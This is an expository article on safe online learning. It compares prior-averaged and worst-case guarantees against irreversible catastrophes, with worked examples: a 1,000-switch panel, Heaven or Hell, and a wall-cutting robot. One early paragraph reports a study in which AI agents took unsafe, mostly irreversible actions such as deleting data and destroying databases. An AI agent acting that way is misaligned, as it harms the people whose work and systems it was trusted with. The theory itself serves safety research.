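# Prior-averaged and worst-case guarantees against catastrophic errors in online learning

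## Online learning when one error cannot be undone

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that must act while they are still learning. A learner receives inputs one at a time, takes an action on each, and adjusts to any feedback it gets. Theorists usually score it on its long-run total, so early errors have little effect on the score if the learner improves fast enough afterwards. This is sensible for a system that recommends films, but works much less well when a single error can end the run. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose careful driving next year cannot offset a fatal crash today.

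In this literature, a catastrophe is an error from which the learner can never recover. Theorems that limit the chance of catastrophe come in two main kinds. Some bound the average chance over many possible environments, weighted by how plausible each looked in advance, and others bound the chance in every environment of a stated class. Both kinds can start from the same simple model of the learner's situation.

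Most mistakes are not catastrophes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted 2,518 runs of AI agents on tasks such as software engineering, and in 343 of them the agent solved the task despite a flagged mistake. In the paper's safety audit, a judge model flagged 65 actions as unsafe and classed three quarters of them as irreversible. These mostly overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. The number of actions flagged as unsafe depended a good deal on the choice of judge. An irreversible action is not necessarily catastrophic, since an agent can permanently lose a scratch file and still finish the job.

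### The protocol

Fix a number of rounds in advance and call it the horizon, $T$. In round $t$ an input $x_t$ arrives, say a patient's scan. Chance may supply the inputs, or an opponent may pick them. Behind them stands the environment: the fixed but unknown rule that says which actions are safe on which inputs, and with what probability. The learner sees the input but not the rule, and depending on the model it can do some or all of the following:

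- act on its own judgement;
- abstain, which means declining to act and taking a known safe default instead;
- query a mentor, a supervisor who, when asked, shows the action they would take on the current input.

Then a catastrophe happens or it does not. If it does not, the next round begins.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can act or query a mentor. Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor, arguing that one human supervisor per deployed system may be impractical, and let the learner choose between abstaining and following a policy it already has. In their model, the reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. A learner that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received for acting, so it cannot abstain in dangerous rounds and still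 learn from them.

Without a limit on queries, the problem is trivial, because a learner that asks its mentor in every round is exactly as safe as the mentor but saves the mentor no work. Theorists therefore require the share of rounds with a query to fall towards zero as $T$ grows.

The central quantity is $\mu(x,a)$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $a$ on input $x$, given that no catastrophe has happened earlier. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner never observes this probability, and its only feedback is the mentor's answers. They point out that people in the real world see whether a disaster occurred, and perhaps notice a near miss, but do not observe the probability itself.

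### Why survival is a product

Write $S_t$ for the event that round $t$ passes without catastrophe. The chain rule of probability breaks the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds into a sequence of conditional chances:

$$\Pr(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_T) = \Pr(S_1)\,\Pr(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots \Pr(S_T \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance of getting through one round given survival up to that point, which is how $\mu$ was defined. So for a given sequence of inputs and actions the overall chance of survival is

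$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, a_t).$$

The rounds need not be independent of one another, because the condition "no earlier catastrophe" is already inside every factor.

Multiplying a learner's per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe can reveal risks that averaging them does not. Suppose one learner has a 99% chance of getting through each of 100 rounds. Its average is 0.99, and its chance of surviving all of them is about 37%. A second learner is perfectly safe in 99 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one. Its average is also 0.99, but its chance of surviving all 100 rounds is zero.

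### Sublinear and subconstant regret

Regret measures how far a learner falls short of some reference, here the mentor. If the mentor would take action $\pi^m(x_t)$ on input $x_t$, then the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, a_t),$$

the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. At 0 the learner is as safe as the mentor. At 1 the mentor was sure to survive and the learner was sure not to.

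This makes the measure only as good as the mentor. If the mentor's chance of survival approaches zero over a long run, a learner can match the mentor by being just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system if no mentor is nearly always safe.

Ordinary online learning aims for sublinear regret, which means that the total shortfall over all rounds may grow, but more slowly than $T$, so the shortfall per round tends to zero. This goal is too weak when an error can be catastrophic. With the product formula above, $R_T$ never exceeds 1, so $R_T/T$ goes to zero even for a learner that is certain to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding catastrophe requires subconstant regret, meaning that the total itself goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

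Plaut and colleagues give a small example of the difference. Suppose the learner survives each round with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and the mentor is perfectly safe. The learner's risk per round is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. Summed over $T$ rounds, the risk is $\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear, so the learner does well by the usual standard. But its chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is $(1 - 1/\sqrt{T})^T$, roughly $e^{-\sqrt{T}}$, which tends to zero. With 100 planned rounds, the risk is 10% per round and the learner has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of surviving them all. With 10,000, the risk per round falls to 1%, but survival is even less likely.

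Here is the same calculation for two smaller risks:

| Risk in each round | Risk summed over all rounds | Survival, $T = 100$ | Survival, $T = 10{,}000$ | Survival as $T$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.00003 | below $10^{-43}$ | tends to 0 |
| $1/T$ | 1 | 0.366 | 0.368 | tends to $1/e \approx 0.368$ |
| $1/T^{3/2}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.905 | 0.990 | tends to 1 |

The pattern is general. If $r_t$ is the risk in round $t$, then

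$$1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - r_t) \;\le\; e^{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t}.$$

The left-hand inequality says that a small total risk is enough for near-certain survival, and the right-hand one says that nothing less will do.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total goes to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, not as the rounds $t$ go by within a single run. Within a run, the total never falls, because each round either adds to it or leaves it unchanged. The learner knows $T$ at the start and sets its caution accordingly, so a learner that plans for 10,000 rounds takes less risk in round 1 than one that plans for 100.

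### The Heaven or Hell problem

In most of learning theory, a learner finds out which actions are dangerous by trying them. The usual assumptions bound the loss from a bad action and let the learner try again. Some models reset the learner to a starting state after each episode. Others assume that it can reach every state from every other state, and still others cap the loss from any single action.

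Without these assumptions, no learner can do well in every environment. Marcus Hutter showed this in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) with two environments. In the first, opening with action 0 earns a reward of 1 in every round, and opening with action 1 earns 0 in every round. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The learner has tried neither action and cannot tell which is better before it chooses. An agent that knows the environment collects $T$ over $T$ rounds, but a learner with a fixed opening move collects $T$ in one environment and 0 in the other. Hutter later called this the HeavenHell example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

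Randomising can lower the worst-case chance of ruin only to a half. If the learner picks action 0 with probability $p$, its chance of ruin is $p$ in one environment and $1-p$ in the other. The larger of these is at least a half, and equals a half only when the learner picks each action with equal probability. More computing power or a better algorithm would not change this, because the learner can get evidence about which action is ruinous only by taking one of them.

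One response is to change what counts as success. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), require only that a learner eventually do as well as any policy could from the situation it has reached. They note that a learner that enters an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy would do better there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), prove that an agent must keep trying everything to be sure of becoming optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, because such an offer would give the agent a reason to stop exploring. Under this assumption, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.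 They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself.

### What a positive result has to add

Every theorem that guarantees safe learning therefore relies on something extra that distinguishes the two actions. The most direct option is to tell the learner from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. This removes the problem, but it also leaves the learner with nothing to learn about safety.

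A safe default is a weaker addition. It gives the learner a third option that is neither heaven nor hell, but it does not determine when the learner should leave the default. Liaw and Plaut describe a line of work that also assumes a cap on the harm in any one round and a known margin by which the default satisfies the safety requirement. The margin then lets the learner explore with some small known probability. The resulting bounds typically get worse as the margin shrinks.

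A mentor can show the learner the safe action, so the learner need not try the other one. The learner must still decide when to ask, which requires generalizing from what the mentor showed on old inputs to new ones. For this, the literature mostly relies on either an assumption that similar inputs call for similar actions or a prior over environments.

The usual way to make similarity precise is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function can change per unit of distance between inputs. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use spots on an X-ray as an illustration. Suppose that the chance of a spot being cancerous changes by at most 5 percentage points per millimetre of diameter (the figure is invented). Then a 3.1 mm spot and a 3 mm spot differ in risk by at most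 half a point, and what the learner knows about one is a good guide to the other. Now suppose instead that the risk has a cliff, jumping from 2% to 40% at exactly 3 mm. Two spots on either side of that line can be arbitrarily close in size and still differ by 38 points, so no finite $L$ satisfies the inequality. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the input would not place those two spots close together, though they grant that constructing such a description may be hard.

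Similarity to a familiar input also becomes less useful with distance. Liaw and Plaut show this with a version of Heaven or Hell that includes a safe default. Acting is known to have a positive reward on one familiar input, and that reward can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose every input the learner meets is at distance $T$, where $T$ is also the number of rounds. The reward for acting might still be 1, or it might be $1 - LT$. A learner that always abstains gives up a total of $T$ in the first environment, while a single action in the second loses $LT - 1$. Both amounts grow in proportion to $T$, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. For such a case, Liaw and Plaut advise abstaining in every round, which is safe but yields no reward.

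The remaining addition is a prior, a probability for each possible environment that is fixed before any evidence comes in. The posterior is those probabilities updated on the evidence. In a text puzzle from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent wants to open a chest and has a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer works but the key never does. Suppose the agent's prior puts 10% on the changed world, and it tries the key and fails. Failure was certain in the changed world and had a 20% chance in the normal one, so the posterior for the changed world is $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 36%. A second failure raises it to about 74%. The hammer becomes the better choice once the changed world's probability passes about 44%, so this agent tries the key twice and then switches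 to the hammer.

The agent can reason this way because it survives when a key fails and can try something else. If the wrong tool set off an explosion, the first failure would be fatal, so the agent would have to choose using only its prior. Suppose the prior assigns 10% probability to the environment in which the key is fatal. The agent then calculates a 10% risk of death from trying the key, but the risk is 100% if that environment is the actual one.

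## What each kind of guarantee asserts

The agent's two figures for the risk of trying the key, 10% and 100%, are both correct. The 100% is the chance of catastrophe in one environment, and the 10% is the average chance over all the environments the agent considered possible. A safety theorem can bound either figure, and the phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" can appear in both kinds of theorem.

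### Two bounds on one function

An environment fixes $\mu(x,a)$ for every input and action, so the single letter $\mu$ can stand for the whole environment. Choose a learner and a horizon $T$, and let $p(\mu)$ be the probability that this learner causes a catastrophe within $T$ rounds in environment $\mu$. By the product formula,

$$p(\mu) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,a_t)\right],$$

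where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ averages over everything that can vary while $\mu$ stays fixed. If an opponent picks the inputs, take $p(\mu)$ to be the highest probability of catastrophe that the opponent can bring about.

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the environment class. A worst-case guarantee at level $\delta$ is the statement

$$p(\mu) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Now let $w$ be a prior on $\mathcal{M}$, with weights $w(\mu)$ that sum to 1. A prior-averaged guarantee at level $\delta$ is the statement

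$$\sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\,p(\mu) \le \delta.$$

If the class contains a continuous range of environments, an integral replaces the sum. Both statements are about one fixed learner, and neither covers an environment outside $\mathcal{M}$. A worst-case guarantee therefore also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the class contains the actual environment.

Much of the theory behind these definitions comes from multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown mean. Regret is the reward lost by not always picking the best action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls the worst-case viewpoint frequentist and the prior-averaged one Bayesian. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (Baudry, Suzuki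 and Honda, 2023) adds the instance-dependent bound, which is a separate bound for each environment. The largest of these is a worst-case bound, though it may be too large to be useful.

The expected value of $R_T$, the regret against a mentor, is the learner's catastrophe probability minus the mentor's, so it equals $p(\mu)$ when the mentor is perfectly safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a later version of their paper on continuous spaces, requires the largest expected regret over all allowed environments and mentor policies to be subconstant. This is a worst-case guarantee whose $\delta$ shrinks as the horizon grows.

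### Three sources of probability

Every probability in a safe-learning theorem is an average over something, and there are three candidates:

- the learner's own randomness, as when it decides by a virtual coin toss whether to query its mentor;
- noise in the environment and the inputs, since a risky action may or may not cause a catastrophe on this occasion, and chance may determine which inputs arrive;
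- the draw of the environment from a prior.

The function $p(\mu)$ averages over the learner's randomness and the noise, with the environment held fixed. A prior-averaged guarantee also averages over the draw of the environment.

Worst-case theorems also differ in how much they average. Plaut and colleagues prove one bound for two settings. In the first, each input comes from a distribution that cannot concentrate too much on any small region, and the expectation is over both the inputs and the algorithm's random choices. In the second, an adversary chooses the inputs directly, so the expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices.

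Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a learner in the same environment, and each copy has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the 1% comes from independent coin tosses or noise, the chance that at least one copy fails is about 63%, and the chance that all fail is negligible. If the 1% comes entirely from the draw of the environment, there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that every copy does. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Repeatedly testing the learner in its actual environment would soon distinguish the two cases, but each failure during testing would be a catastrophe.

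Baudry and colleagues note that Bayesian guarantees are especially useful when a learner encounters many problems drawn from the same prior. The average over environments is then close to an observable failure rate. If a learner only ever faces one environment, there is no such failure rate, and the average describes the evaluator's uncertainty.

### A thousand equally likely environments

In one example, a learner must press one of the 1,000 switches on a control panel a single time. One switch causes irreparable harm, and the other 999 are harmless. The learner has no information about which switch is harmful. There are 1,000 possible environments, one for each position of the harmful switch, and the prior gives each a weight of 0.001.

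Here are three learners:

| Learner | Catastrophe probability by environment | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses switch 1 | 1 in one environment, 0 in the other 999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Presses one of the first ten switches at random | 0.1 in ten environments, 0 in the other 990 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Presses any switch at random | 0.001 in all 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

All three learners satisfy a prior-averaged guarantee with $\delta = 0.001$. Only the learner that chooses among all the switches satisfies the worst-case guarantee at that level. The learner that always presses switch 1 is certain to cause a catastrophe if switch 1 is the fatal one, and the prior-averaged guarantee does not rule this out.

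The learner that chooses uniformly at random among all 1,000 switches has a worst-case guarantee because the randomness is its own. Its chance of pressing the fatal switch is 0.001 even if the prior is wrong. The learner that always presses switch 1 relies on the prior's assumption that every switch is equally likely to be fatal. If electricians tend to make switch 1 the fatal one, that learner's risk is much higher than 0.001.

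In the Heaven or Hell problem, randomising could reduce the worst-case probability of catastrophe only to a half. It helps more with the panel because almost every switch is safe.

### What a low average does imply

A low average still limits how much of the prior can sit on dangerous environments. Take any threshold $s > 0$ and look only at the environments with $p(\mu) \ge s$. They contribute at least $s$ times their total weight to the average, and no environment contributes a negative amount. So

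$$s \cdot w\big(\{\mu : p(\mu) \ge s\}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\mu w(\mu)\,p(\mu) \;\le\; \delta,$$

and dividing by $s$ gives Markov's inequality:

$$w\big(\{\mu : p(\mu) \ge s\}\big) \le \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, environments with a risk of 1% or more can have a total prior weight of at most 10%. Those with a risk of at least 50% can have at most 0.2%, and those where catastrophe is certain can have at most 0.1%. The control panel example shows that the inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. The learner that chooses among the first ten switches has a risk of 0.1 in exactly ten environments, and their combined weight of 0.01 equals $\delta/s$ for $s = 0.1$.

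Markov's inequality bounds the weight of the dangerous environments without identifying them. To say something about one named environment, suppose that the class is countable, so that each environment can have a positive weight of its own. A single term of a sum of non-negative terms is no larger than the whole sum. Therefore $w(\mu)\,p(\mu) \le \delta$, and

$$p(\mu) \le \frac{\delta}{w(\mu)}.$$

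The prior-weighted guarantee bounds the probability of catastrophe in environment $\mu$ by $\delta/w(\mu)$, where $\delta$ bounds the average probability under the prior. Like a worst-case guarantee, it holds in every environment with positive weight, but it weakens as the weight falls. It is informative only where $w(\mu) > \delta$, since otherwise the bound is at least 1. On the control panel, $\delta$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 0.001, so the bound is 1 and doesn't rule out catastrophe. Using it to guarantee a risk of at most 1% in each of the 1,000 environments would require an average risk of at most 0.00001.

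*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) applies the same division to ordinary regret, bounding regret in the true model by the prior-averaged regret divided by the true model's prior weight. This is valid because regret against the best action is never negative. Regret against a mentor can be negative, if the learner is safer than the mentor. If it were $+0.5$ in one of two equally likely environments and $-0.5$ in the other, the average would be zero, and the division would give a bound of zero, which is false in the first environment. With an imperfect mentor, the safe course is to apply the division to the catastrophe probability itself, which is never negative.

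For catastrophe risk, dividing by the prior weight is exact in the worst case, because all of the average risk can sit in one environment. Liu and Li show that Thompson Sampling also does worse when the true model has low prior weight. This standard algorithm draws one model from its posterior in each round and takes the action that is best under that model. Their hard case has two actions and two models. One action gives a reward half the time in both models. The other gives a reward slightly more than half the time in the true model and slightly less than half the time in the false one.

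The action that gives the same reward in both models provides no evidence about which model is true. A learner that starts with weight 0.001 on the true model will therefore take a thousand rounds, on average, to first try the better action. Liu and Li prove that the regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{T/w}$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight and $T$, the number of rounds, is at least $1/w$. Making the weight a hundred times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. They divide the known prior-averaged bound by $w$ and get an upper bound that exceeds $\sqrt{T/w}$ only by a logarithmic factor, so the upper bound is nearly tight in this case. Every error in their model is recoverable, so their learner eventually tries the better action, but a learner that could die on its first attempt might never do so.

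With a continuous prior, the situation is worse. If a danger threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal density, each exact position has probability zero, and $\delta/w(\mu)$ is meaningless. Liu and Li remark that for an uncountable class with no continuity between models, the worst-case regret of Thompson Sampling grows in proportion to time under most models. Continuity would allow a partial repair. Suppose a group $B$ of similar environments has total weight $w(B)$, and the learner's risk varies by at most $\eta$ within the group. The average risk within $B$ is at most $\delta/w(B)$, so each member of the group has

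$$p(\mu) \le \frac{\delta}{w(B)} + \eta.$$

This needs the risk to change gradually from one environment to its neighbours, which a prior-averaged theorem does not by itself establish.

### Changing the prior

The prior in a theorem may differ from the prior of the person relying on it. Let $w$ be the prior in the theorem and $v$ the evaluator's prior. Since every $p(\mu)$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_\mu v(\mu)p(\mu) - \sum_\mu w(\mu)p(\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\mu:\,v(\mu)>w(\mu)} \big(v(\mu)-w(\mu)\big) \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(v,w).$$

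The quantity on the right is the total variation distance. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Here an event is a set of environments, and the difference is largest for the set of environments to which $v$ gives more weight than $w$. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the same limit in the other direction.

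The evaluator can therefore conclude that the average risk is at most $\delta + \mathrm{TV}(v,w)$. This is reassuring only if the two priors are very close. For example, if $\mathrm{TV}(v,w) = 0.01$, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of environments differ by at most one percentage point, a guarantee of 0.001 under $w$ becomes a guarantee of 0.011 under $v$.

Comparing the weights by ratio can give a tighter bound. If $v(\mu) \le C\,w(\mu)$ for every environment, then the average under $v$ is at most $C\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, an evaluator who at most doubles the weight of each environment gets a bound of 0.002. But $C$ can be enormous even when the total variation distance is small, because $v$ may give modest weight to an environment that has almost none under $w$.

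Now let $v$ be a point mass on the actual environment $\mu^*$, so that it gives $\mu^*$ weight 1 and everything else weight 0. The average under this prior is simply $p(\mu^*)$. Its total variation distance from $w$ is $1 - w(\mu^*)$, and the smallest valid $C$ is $1/w(\mu^*)$. For $\delta = 0.001$ the two bounds come out as follows:

| Prior weight of the actual environment | Total variation bound, $\delta + 1 - w(\mu^*)$ | Ratio bound, $\delta/w(\mu^*)$ |
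|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio bound restates the prior-weighted guarantee. It and the total variation bound both become vacuous when the actual environment's weight falls to $\delta$. Above that weight, the ratio bound is never weaker than the total variation bound. The total variation bound is already poor at a weight of 0.5, because a person who assigns the truth probability 0.5 is halfway to the maximum possible total variation distance from it.

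The extreme case is a prior that puts all its mass on the wrong environment. Liu and Li observe that the prior-averaged regret of Thompson Sampling is trivially zero when the prior is a point mass, because the learner acts optimally for the one environment in the prior and the average includes no other. They therefore say that the definition of Bayes regret essentially assumes a correct prior, and that a bound on it does not show how well the algorithm works in individual problems. Foster and Rakhlin likewise stress that their Bayesian analysis of Thompson Sampling depends on access to the true prior.

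### Why impossibility proofs use averages

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it:

$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,p(\mu) \;\le\; \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} p(\mu).$$

A worst-case guarantee therefore implies a prior-averaged one at the same level, under every prior on the class. Likewise, a high average under even one prior implies a high worst case. But a low average does not imply a low worst case, and the learner that always presses switch 1 is a counterexample.

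Impossibility theorems use the left-to-right reading. They aim to show that every learner has a high risk in at least one environment, which may differ between learners. A single environment chosen in advance isn't enough to show this, because in any survivable environment some learner happens to make all the right moves. The proof therefore uses a prior over several environments and shows that every learner has a high average risk under it. Each learner's risk must then be at least that high in at least one of those environments.

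Heaven or Hell is the simplest case. Let $\mu_0$ be the environment where action 0 is fatal and $\mu_1$ the one where action 1 is, and imagine that a fair coin decides between them. A learner that picks action 0 with probability $q$ then has an average risk of

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12.$$

The unknown $q$ cancels, so every learner has a risk of at least a half in one of the two environments. The coin is used only in the proof, so the conclusion doesn't depend on believing in it. A low average risk is useful only if the prior is reasonable. But if every learner has a high average risk under some prior, even an absurd one, then no learner can have a low risk in every environment.

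For two environments, comparing $q$ with $1-q$ gave the same bound. Averaging is more useful when there are many environments. Suppose the learner faces ten such choices in a row, and a separate fair coin flip determines which action is fatal each time. Surviving one choice provides no evidence about the next, so even an adaptive learner survives all ten with an average probability of $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Every learner therefore has at least a 99.9% risk of choosing a fatal action in at least one of the 1,024 possible environments, although the argument does not identify which one. Plaut and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem using a similar family of environments, in which each bit of a string determines the safe action in one section of the input space.

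Learners usually have some evidence, and the argument can allow for it. Suppose the learner sees a signal before choosing between the two actions, and let $d$ be the total variation distance between the signal's distributions in $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The probability of picking action 0 can then differ by at most $d$ between the two environments, so $p(\mu_0) + p(\mu_1) \ge 1-d$ and the average risk is at least $(1-d)/2$. For example, suppose a warning light correctly indicates the fatal action 60% of the time. It comes on with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, so $d = 0.2$ and the average risk is at least 0.4. A learner that trusts the light has a risk of exactly 0.4 in both environments, so no better bound is possible.

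Foster and Rakhlin use the same kind of comparison to prove lower bounds for bandits. They look for models that are hard to tell apart and that no algorithm can handle all at once. In their example, one action is best in a base model, and each alternative model makes a different action slightly better still. An algorithm that does well in the base model mostly takes that model's best action, so there is some other action that it rarely tries. It then has little evidence about whether that other action is best, and it behaves almost the same way in the model where that action is best.

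A lower bound on prior-averaged regret carries over to the worst case, but an upper bound in general does not, even when it holds "for any prior". *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that the algorithm's prior-averaged regret over $n$ rounds with $K$ actions is at most $14\sqrt{nK}$, whatever the prior. It also shows that there is a prior under which every algorithm has an average regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{nK}$. This lower bound also applies to worst-case regret, since each algorithm must do at least that badly in some environment.

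The upper bound does not imply a worst-case bound, even though it holds for every prior. If one fixed learner met it under every prior, including the point masses that put all their weight on a single environment, the bound would hold in every environment. But Thompson Sampling takes the prior as an input, so changing the prior also changes the learner. The theorem therefore covers a family of learners, each averaged over its own prior. In Liu and Li's two-model case, the regret they prove exceeds $14\sqrt{nK}$ when the true model's prior weight is small enough and the run is long enough. The minimax theorem connects the best achievable averages to the best achievable worst case, but only through the prior that is hardest for learners.

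## How noise and ignorance each turn a cliff into a slope

A learner can safely copy what worked on a similar input only if the risk of catastrophe changes gradually between inputs. At a cliff, the risk changes abruptly. Noise can turn the cliff into a slope in the environment the learner faces. Ignorance can do so only in the evaluator's average over environments, even though the two slopes can look identical on a graph.

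Take a robot that cuts grooves in a wall for electric cable. Behind the plaster, a gas pipe runs parallel to the surface at a depth of $\theta$ millimetres. If the blade goes deeper than $\theta$, it opens the pipe, and the explosion destroys the robot and the house. Let $x$ now stand for the depth the robot sets. With a perfectly accurate blade, the risk of a cut is

$$r_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le \theta, \\ 1 & \text{if } x > \theta. \end{cases}$$

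This is a cliff at $\theta$.

### Noise in the blade

Real blades wobble. Suppose the blade actually reaches a depth of $x + sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable that takes a fresh value on every cut, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the wobble. The blade hits the pipe when $x + sZ > \theta$, which means $Z > (\theta - x)/s$. The normal curve is symmetric, so this has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\theta}{s}\right),$$

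where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The risk is 50% if the robot aims exactly at the pipe, 16% if it aims one standard deviation short, and 2.3% if it aims two short.

The slope of this curve is $\frac{1}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-\theta}{s}\right)$, where $\phi$ is the bell curve itself. The bell curve peaks at $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$, so the slope never exceeds $0.4/s$. The risk therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant in the environment where the robot is working.

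Gaussian noise has this effect on any risk curve, however jagged. Machine learning engineers use this in randomized smoothing, adding noise to a classifier's inputs to make its output more stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the general result. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then applying the inverse of $\Phi$, produces a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$.

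For noise of standard deviation 1, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) shows that where the smoothed function has the value $v$, its slope is at most $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(v))$. A cliff reaches this limit exactly, so no other risk curve is steeper after smoothing at the same level of risk. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant before smoothing gets a gentler slope, because it cannot jump from 0 to 1. The limit is much lower where the risk is small. At a risk of 1%, with noise of standard deviation $s$, it is about $0.027/s$, one fifteenth of the maximum.

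### Ignorance about the pipe

Now suppose the blade is perfect but the evaluator does not know where the pipe is. From old plans, the evaluator expects it at a depth of about $m$, and holds a normal prior on $\theta$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The averaged risk of setting depth $x$ is the prior probability that the pipe is shallower than $x$:

$$\int r_\theta(x)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta = \Pr(\theta < x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right).$$

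This is the same curve as before, with $m$ in place of $\theta$, and its maximum slope is again $0.4/s$. But no environment has this risk curve, because in each one the risk is 0 down to the pipe and 1 beyond it. At $x = m$, the average risk is 50% because half of the prior weight is on environments where the cut is fatal.

The slope of the averaged risk curve at $x$ is the prior density of a cliff at $x$. Setting the blade one millimetre deeper raises the average risk by the prior weight of the environments whose pipe lies within that millimetre, because the risk rises from 0 to 1 in those environments and doesn't change in the others.

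### Noise and ignorance together

In practice both are present. Let $s_n$ be the standard deviation of the wobble and $s_i$ that of the evaluator's prior, and write the pipe's depth as $m + s_i W$, where $W$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $Z$. A catastrophe happens when

$$s_n Z - s_i W > m - x.$$

The left side is normal with variance $s_n^2 + s_i^2$, so the averaged risk is

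$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{s_n^2+s_i^2}}\right), \quad\text{with maximum slope}\quad \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{s_n^2+s_i^2}}.$$

In the actual environment the pipe does not move, so only the wobble smooths the cliff. The risk is $\Phi((x-\theta)/s_n)$. Its maximum slope is $0.4/s_n$, which is $\sqrt{1+(s_i/s_n)^2}$ times the maximum slope of the average curve.

With 1 mm of noise and 10 mm of ignorance, the factor is about ten. The averaged risk never rises by more than 4 percentage points per millimetre, while the actual risk rises by up to 40. Suppose the evaluator expects the pipe at 50 mm and it is really at 40 mm:

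| Depth set | Evaluator's averaged risk | Risk in the actual environment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 2.3% | below $10^{-23}$ |
| 38 mm | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| 39 mm | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| 40 mm | 16.0% | 50% |
| 41 mm | 18.5% | 84.1% |
| 42 mm | 21.3% | 97.7% |

The evaluator overestimates the risk well short of the pipe and greatly underestimates it close to the pipe. In the actual environment, the risk rises from 1% to 99% within 4.7 mm, while the averaged curve takes 47 mm to rise as much. More ignorance would flatten the averaged curve further without making the wall any safer.

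Engineers who assess nuclear plants for earthquakes keep the two sources separate for this reason. They plot a component's chance of failure against the strength of the shaking. In a common model, the shaking a component can withstand is a median value multiplied by two random factors, one for inherent variation and one for uncertainty about the median. Engineers can combine these factors into a single average curve, but they usually measure capacity as the shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%.

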